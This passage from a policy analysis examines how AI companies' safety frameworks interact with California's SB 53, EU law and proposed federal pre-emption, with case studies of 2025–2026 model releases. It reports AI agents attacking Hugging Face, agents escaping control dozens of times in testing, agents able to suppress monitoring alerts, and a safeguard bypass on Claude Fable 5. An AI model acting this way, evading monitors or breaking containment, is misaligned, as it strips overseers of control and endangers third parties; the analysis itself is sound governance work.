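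The California compliance framework refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, but the appendix's legal status is also unclear. If it counts as part of the compliance framework, OpenAI must comply with it and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If the reference is only a pointer, OpenAI can change the appendix freely. The phrase "additional detail" slightly favours the second reading, but a regulator could reasonably argue that the appendix is included because a framework must describe governance somewhere.

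On the first reading, the chief executive could change the legally binding compliance framework by amending a voluntary policy, without the legal review that OpenAI promises for the framework.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training through deployment, including sandboxing (running models in isolated environments) and monitoring. It does not replace either framework. If it describes stronger safeguards than the frameworks require, OpenAI may be free to change them later, but the ban on misleading statements would apply to the description.

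The simplest remedy would be a rule that a change to one document takes effect only after someone has checked the other. OpenAI's lawyers already decide which updates the compliance framework needs, so they could do the checking. The company could also give each threshold a single definition that both documents cite. This would prevent accidental differences but bring back the legal obstacles to revising a definition quickly.

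### How governments limit conflict

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions. This power is in the law's rules on reporting safety incidents, so it appears to let companies meet a designated federal reporting standard instead of California's, an arrangement lawyers call substituted compliance. It does not appear to replace the duty to publish and follow a framework.

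The provision covers only federal standards, so California could not use it to accept the European code. The code lets signatories rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, and SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so a common standard could make the documents more alike over time. But no regulator yet treats another regulator's acceptance of a model as its own.

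Companies have filled some of the gap themselves. OpenAI can use one model report for both Europe and California because their rules mostly specify what the report must contain, not its format. Anthropic goes further and recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, so that developers do not gravitate to the most lenient jurisdiction.

California also bars cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models, which prevents conflicts between local and state law. The most contested question in this area is whether Congress should likewise override state rules.

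### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. As of early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empts the state frontier-AI laws, so SB 53 applies in full. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts at pre-emption in the past year.

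Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. The order puts pressure on states but doesn't cancel their laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission went further and sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override state AI laws that conflict with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

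Courts have not settled the argument. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced it with a milder law before any court ruled. Political pressure has also worked without a lawsuit. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill resembling SB 53, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

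Congress could override the states, but it has struggled to agree on how. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a later draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would pre-empt state laws for three years. The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses.

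Section 9(b) of that bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It isn't clear whether "new" would spare laws already in force. The bill would keep generally applicable law, protections for minors, state purchasing rules and rules for those who deploy or use AI.

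On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the section into "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

If a federal standard set only a floor, the strictest binding rule would still govern, and a company would compare the federal standard with California's just as it now compares California's with Europe's. If federal law completely overrode state law, the federal rule would govern even where a state rule was stricter. A compliance framework written for SB 53 would then become a voluntary policy in the United States unless federal law required something similar, though OpenAI's would still have a legal purpose in Europe.

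Schruers argues for one national standard because differing rules and definitions burden companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones. That concern is weaker for frontier laws, which place most of their duties on a few very large companies and use nearly the same definitions. Doug Fiefia, the Republican lawmaker behind the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes broad pre-emption and told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any remaining direct contradictions.

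The November elections make a complete override less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto a bill that left strict state laws in place.

Even if federal law set only a floor, courts would need a way to decide which law is more protective. A federal law might require independent audits, which California does not, but allow vaguer frameworks than New York does. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they might find the federal law more protective because of its audits, and it would then displace New York's requirement for detail. If they compared the laws provision by provision, both requirements would stand, and a developer would have to meet both before releasing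 a model nationwide.

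## How the documents are enforced and what enforcement does to their wording

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it has published and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it implements the framework or whether it complies. If staff skip an outside test that the framework promises before each release, the company breaks the duty to comply. If the company then states in the system card that it followed its framework, that statement is probably another violation. The company could defend the statement as reasonable and made in good faith, perhaps because the people who wrote the card didn't know the test had been skipped, but SB 53 has no similar defence for skipping the test.

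The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it, so competitors, customers and campaign groups can complain but can't take the developer to court under SB 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. If a company left four promised risk assessments out of one launch, a court might count one violation or four.

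Either total would be small for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, and delaying a major launch by a week could easily cost it more than the maximum penalty. New York's law, from 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, which is still small for a company of that size.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. A provider risks a fine if it breaches its duties under the AI Act, gives the Commission misleading information, or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall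 a model, and fine it for refusing.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, so these fines are for breaches of the Act, but the Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets the amount. A provider's framework also matters as evidence. If a company told the AI Office that it would withhold any model above a certain tier and then released one, it would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risk adequately. The Commission has had little time to use these powers, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

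### Consumer-protection and securities law

A company can exempt a promise from SB 53's duty to comply by putting it in a voluntary policy. Laws against deceiving customers are harder to avoid because they apply to what a company tells the public in any document.

California used these older laws against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices.

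California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepted that argument, internal rules could have legal consequences even for a company that had never designated them under SB 53. OpenAI disputes the state's account, and its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

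*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, along with monitoring systems and secure testing environments. That sum is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the number of violations could be much larger. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers who received a misleading statement, the total would be $250 million. A court order could cost OpenAI even more because it could change how the company trains and tests its models, whereas SB 53's enforcement provision offers only a civil penalty.

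On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and several other legal theories. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state later asked a court to halt OpenAI's frontier work temporarily unless an outside party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would make outside oversight a condition of developing a model, which none of the three state frontier laws does.

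Securities law could also apply to voluntary safety policies. A company that raises money, even privately, must not mislead investors about facts that would matter to them. If it told investors that its safety procedures controlled a serious risk, while its executives knew that staff ignored those procedures, an investor who lost money might have a claim. The investor would generally have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. American courts often treat general aims, such as a commitment to put safety first, as too vague to mislead anyone, so a specific promise carries more legal risk.

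### How anyone would discover a breach

Most steps in a release decision leave no public record. An outsider can see that a system card lacks a promised test result, but not whether the safety advisers had time to read the results. The authorities therefore depend heavily on employees and on reports from the companies.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A salesperson who learned of a skipped test would probably not qualify for these protections and would have to rely on California's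 general whistleblower law.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

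The Hugging Face attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's AI law, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attack was among the most serious known failures of control at an AI company, and the public learned of OpenAI's role because OpenAI disclosed it. The company has since asked the state to strengthen the law. But voluntary disclosure is an unreliable substitute for a legal duty, because AI companies often disclosed similar breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, as Reuters notes.

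An investigation can uncover more. California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. According to the office, OpenAI then admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. So even a formal demand may not produce a full record, and it took a cyberattack on another company to prompt this demand. In its press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, but it did not describe any routine inspections.

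Regular audits would make enforcement less dependent on accidents and leaks. Illinois will require them from 2028, and some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. California's two 2026 laws on auditors might improve the supply of qualified people, but they don't require developers to hire any. Ziosi argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

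Companies have voluntarily promised some outside checks. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late or that the board never received it, but a review of procedure doesn't cover whether the report was right about the danger.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, could notice a problem before a release. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to admitting them and that Altman had pledged to do the same. How useful they are will depend on what they can see and whom they can tell. If they could report only to the company's executives, outsiders would learn little more than they do now.

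| Check | What it could reveal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers under SB 53 | Breaches that only staff know about | In force since January 2026 |
| Incident reports to California | Incidents that meet the narrow legal definition | In force since January 2026 |
| European requests for information and model evaluations | Breaches of the AI Act | Backed by fines since August 2026 |
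| Attorney General's subpoenas | Internal records, if the company hands them over | In use against OpenAI |
| Independent audits in Illinois | Whether a developer complied with the Illinois law | From 2028 |
| California's laws on auditors | Nothing directly, since they regulate the auditors | Signed in September 2026; no duty to have an audit |
| Anthropic's procedural review | Whether staff followed the voluntary policy's main procedures | Promised about once a year |
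| Embedded evaluators | Problems in testing while work continues | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI |

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework under SB 53 came from an outside group that had read published documents. In early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework.

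OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It explained in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. This was the first launch OpenAI had handled this way, and the company added safeguards against hackers who might misuse the model.

The complaint concerned the separate risk that the model itself might act deceptively, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against such behaviour in any model with High cyber capability, and said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

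OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that these safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

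OpenAI's reading has some logic, since safeguards against a model acting on its own matter less if the model can't work alone for long. But OpenAI published its clarification with the model, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand which rule applied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

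Even on its own reading, OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. When it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, it assumed the model was dangerous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but there it relied on indirect tests that suggested the model was not dangerous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Applying the same caution to both questions might have triggered the safeguards under either reading.

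The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or public finding appears to have followed. The complaint shows that outsiders can use SB 53 to accuse a company of a specific breach, but whether OpenAI committed one is unresolved.

SB 53 leaves open who decides what an ambiguous framework means. Vague drafting would protect developers if courts deferred to the company's reading, but it would work against them if courts read unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they sometimes do with contracts. A company might also avoid the duty to publish and justify a material modification by calling the change a clarification.

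The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September 2026, that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assessing each new model on four risks and assigning it a tier. The system cards instead reported results under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

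OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied and repeated its account of how the two documents relate, but that account doesn't explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about disclosure. If it never assigned them, the breach would be much clearer than the one alleged in the February complaint, because the duty doesn't depend on interpreting an ambiguous condition.

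### Why a company might promise less

Both complaints relied on promises specific enough for outsiders to check. If OpenAI had promised only to consider appropriate safeguards, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about. The February complaint also depended on OpenAI's caution in treating the model as High without definitive evidence. A lawyer trying to prevent similar complaints might recommend looser promises and a higher standard of proof before declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

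Candid reporting carries a similar risk. California's suit relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, including one about agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts. A company could respond by publishing less, but that wouldn't necessarily be safer, because the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem.

SB 53's penalties are small enough to weaken this incentive. Even a 50% chance of a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $500,000, which gives a company little reason to redesign its safety policy. Bad publicity, a court order or a large consumer-protection claim would be a stronger reason. Because those can also result from a voluntary promise, a separate compliance document offers only partial protection.

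### The Responsible Scaling Policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the clearest case of a leading developer promising less. GovAI describes the main changes.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause development and deployment if the required safeguards are not ready | No general commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current capabilities | Set out only for the next level |
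| Protecting weights against attackers backed by a state | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated research | A threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, which required a case that the risks were acceptable, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | One threshold, for fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automated research, with cyber operations under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research and high-stakes sabotage |
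| Public reporting | Mainly system cards | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap as well |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the classifiers, access controls and security it must maintain for models above its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. The rewrite mostly weakened promises about future models. That limits the immediate loss, but those promises covered the models that would be most dangerous.

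Anthropic said the old policy not only risked leaving it behind less careful competitors but also created a bad incentive. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to make that finding, and the policy could have given a misleading picture of the risk. This is a serious argument, and it applies to any rule that attaches heavy consequences to a company's own judgement, including a rule in a framework under SB 53. But having somebody else make the judgement is another way to reduce the incentive.

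Anthropic also came to think that some of its old promises were impractical. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken and claimed that the strictest security standard, meant to withstand the most capable states, isn't currently possible. The company considered it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for capabilities still far off.

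GovAI was rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive on closer reading. It doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and noted that the old commitment had always included an exception. It valued the new reports, especially those on models Anthropic uses only internally, and thought the Roadmap's near-term goals made progress easier to judge than the old, loosely defined safety levels had.

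GovAI still had substantial criticisms. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. GovAI wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. These would not have required Anthropic to stop while competitors continued, so the argument about falling behind does little to explain why Anthropic didn't make them. GovAI also thought that a company that sees regulation as the solution should campaign for it harder than Anthropic had.

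Other critics, according to GovAI, objected that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment to pause in its old policy was binding, then cited the commitment's conditions when dropping it. Some argued that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic later suggested. GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding, which gives readers a reason to be cautious about the new promises too.

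The evidence that SB 53 prompted the rewrite is weak, although the rewrite came less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic had already designated its Frontier Compliance Framework under SB 53, so breaking the old commitment to pause would not have breached the duty to comply. The company's stated reasons were competition, incentives and feasibility. Legal caution may have contributed, perhaps because of the ban on misleading statements, but nothing in the public record shows that it did.

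### Scores for twelve frameworks

Company promises were already vague before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted to AI from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

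In the ideal framework behind the criteria, a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. For example, it could commit to filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests once a model answers half the questions on a certain virology test. The company also shows why that standard would keep the risk below its limit, and commits to pausing if it can't meet the standard. An outsider with the test results could tell whether the company had kept such a promise.

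Actual frameworks scored far below this ideal. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, the study's "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
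| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is useful because it compares AI companies with one another rather than with aviation. A company can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to calculate the risk of losing control of a model. That excuse is harder to make for governance, because at least one competitor has already adopted many of the stronger practices. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described an executive role for risk in any detail.

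The frameworks are often weakest in the passages a regulator would most need. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and California could hardly prove that a company had broken such a commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to helping a company learn than to helping outsiders hold it accountable.

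The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and other reviewers might have scored the same passages differently. The criteria come from industries with decades of experience, so 34% is not a failing grade in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0. The loss of the commitment to pause would presumably lower the score, while the new reports might raise it.

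### Dropping a promise openly

The best argument for legal enforcement is that it stops companies from quietly dropping commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Where a company published no record of its changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had adapted to new evidence or lowered its standards. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

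Under SB 53, a company must revise a promise before breaking it, and employees, journalists and customers can then see what has changed. But the law doesn't require a good justification. If the old Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company could probably have adopted version 3.0 in much the same way, because it published the new text and its reasons anyway. The law would have made more difference to a company that wanted to avoid attention.

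Legal risk does not always make companies promise less, as other changes in 2026 show. Google made its framework more demanding in April, even though the document probably also serves as its SB 53 framework. OpenAI's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which its voluntary framework reportedly omits, because European law requires it to address them. Legal duties therefore seem able to widen the range of risks that a company writes about. They have done less to make the promises precise. Google, for example, does not define the boundary between "significant" and "severe" harm.

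The evidence so far can't separate the effect of enforcement from the effects of competition and experience. The 2025 scores show that vague wording predates SB 53's duty to comply, although companies already knew the law was coming and European duties had begun. No company appears to have been penalized under SB 53, so companies have been responding only to the prospect of enforcement.

A better test would score the same companies again, on the same criteria, after each revision. Legal risk would be the more likely cause if compliance frameworks became vaguer while voluntary policies stayed specific, whereas competition would be a better explanation if both became vaguer. The scorers would have to compare each company's two documents, because a promise missing from the compliance framework may have moved to the voluntary policy, which SB 53's duty to comply does not cover.

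## What the release decisions of 2025 and 2026 show

The influence of a safety document is easiest to see when a company must decide whether and how to release a finished model. Six decisions from 2025 and 2026, along with one Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026, are documented publicly in enough detail to compare the companies' conduct with the written rules. The public record usually shows what prompted each decision and whether the date, the audience or the safeguards changed. It is much less clear on whether a document required the change or managers chose it.

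### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it was unsure whether the model could significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company summarised it, required a higher standard of protection if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one.

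Under the higher standard, AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic added safeguards without changing who could use the model. It introduced real-time classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related content. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are such large files, these limits would make copying them slow and give the company a better chance of noticing a theft.

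Anthropic said it had "proactively decided" to use the higher standard, and that the policy allowed it to apply more protection than it was sure a model needed. But by its own summary of the rule, the protections were compulsory unless Anthropic finished its assessment and found the model clearly below the threshold. The decision therefore seems to have been closer to a requirement than "proactively" suggests. A forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, gives a simpler account, in which evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons and this triggered the protections.

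Anthropic doesn't name the individuals who decided. The policy gave such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The policy's influence is clearest in the preparations. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on the standard because it expected that models after Claude Sonnet 3.7 might need it, although Sonnet 3.7 itself hadn't. A company without a policy might still have added a weapons filter, but it is less likely to have built this combination of filters and theft protection before it knew that any model needed them. The safeguards were ready in time, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have delayed a launch to finish them.

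### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra began with internal tests in early August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, as of the night before, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would expand its testing and slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a requirement of the framework.

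On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI said that at that level the model required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company released it two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the new restrictions, which included stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring of the model's tool use. OpenAI also limited access to the most powerful cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate activity and pause or stop tasks, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

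OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed", so it would be misleading to call this a limited release of the whole model. The tightest restrictions applied to what the model would do rather than who could use it.

This is the clearest example among these cases of a document requiring safeguards. OpenAI defined the threshold before it built the model, cited it when the test results came in, and accepted that crossing it had consequences. But the framework let OpenAI choose the safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework at the time.

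The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to tell how much the Preparedness Framework contributed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the attack and the early evidence about Astra together added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment. The attack might have led to much of that work even without the framework.

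### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, calling it experimental. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, a document on a model's design, tests and limits. It published a fuller technical report in June, when the model became generally available. No safety finding appears to have changed the launch, so the dispute was about when Google should have told the public about its tests.

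The relevant rules were voluntary. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new public releases, and it joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it had kept them. It had said earlier that it would publish full documentation once the model was no longer experimental.

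That defence is weak in substance, because members of the public could already use the model and its label would not have changed any danger it posed. But neither set of commitments gave a clear deadline, so a breach is hard to prove.

California's SB 53 has since settled most of this question by requiring developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model. If Google released a model above the law's computation threshold today and published the report three weeks later, it would probably violate the law. SB 53 would have required Google to publish the test summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day of release, but not to improve the model's safeguards.

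Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and outsiders then disputed whether the company had followed its own rules. The release led to the Midas Project's first complaint. Unlike in the previous case, the alleged breach involved missing safeguards as well as missing information.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not make generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

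Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell to the public, but its *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision to withhold it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy, Anthropic's best-known safety document, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that the risks the policy does cover were low, and that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

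The footnote doesn't mention the Frontier Compliance Framework, which does have tiers for cyber capability. The system card includes tests under that framework, so the framework may have called for some restrictions. But Anthropic attributes the decision to its findings about the model's abilities, not to a rule in either document. Based on the available evidence, managers seem to have chosen the limited release.

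In a discussion under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* on the forum LessWrong, one reading of the footnote was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have meant only that the model's danger was of a kind the policy does not address. This reading fits the text better, since staff did not ignore any rule. Still, the policy left out the risk that mattered most for this model, which is a serious flaw.

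The system card shows how much applying the policy depends on interpretation. As worded in April, the policy's higher weapons threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" certain groups develop weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, under a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold because they make people in those groups generally more productive. Anthropic instead asked whether Mythos Preview could provide something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that it could not.

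Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording to match this narrower interpretation, and the current version does refer to replacing a world-leading specialist. The interpretation is sensible, since a word processor also makes people more productive. But Anthropic wanted to use the model, and it was also the one that decided not to read the text quite literally.

For the first time, Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version of the model widely, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. Nothing in the system card suggests that the model prompted the policy rewrite.

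Another forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company missed its policy's deadline for explaining how a significantly more capable model affects its risk assessment. Whether it did depends on when Anthropic deployed the model publicly. The system card implies that Anthropic had done so by 7 April, the day the card was published. The discussion would have been late if the launch partners already had the model and their access counted as public deployment. So even when a release is stricter than the policy required, there can be doubt about whether the company followed one of the policy's procedures.

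### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had made wider access to models like Mythos conditional on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June 2026 it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small number of trusted partners.

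Anthropic took both models offline three days later. The US Commerce Department had sent it a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Existing export regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

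Both claims were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

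The trigger for the directive was a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

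Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But the tests come from the company whose product the government had suspended, and the government may have had information it did not share.

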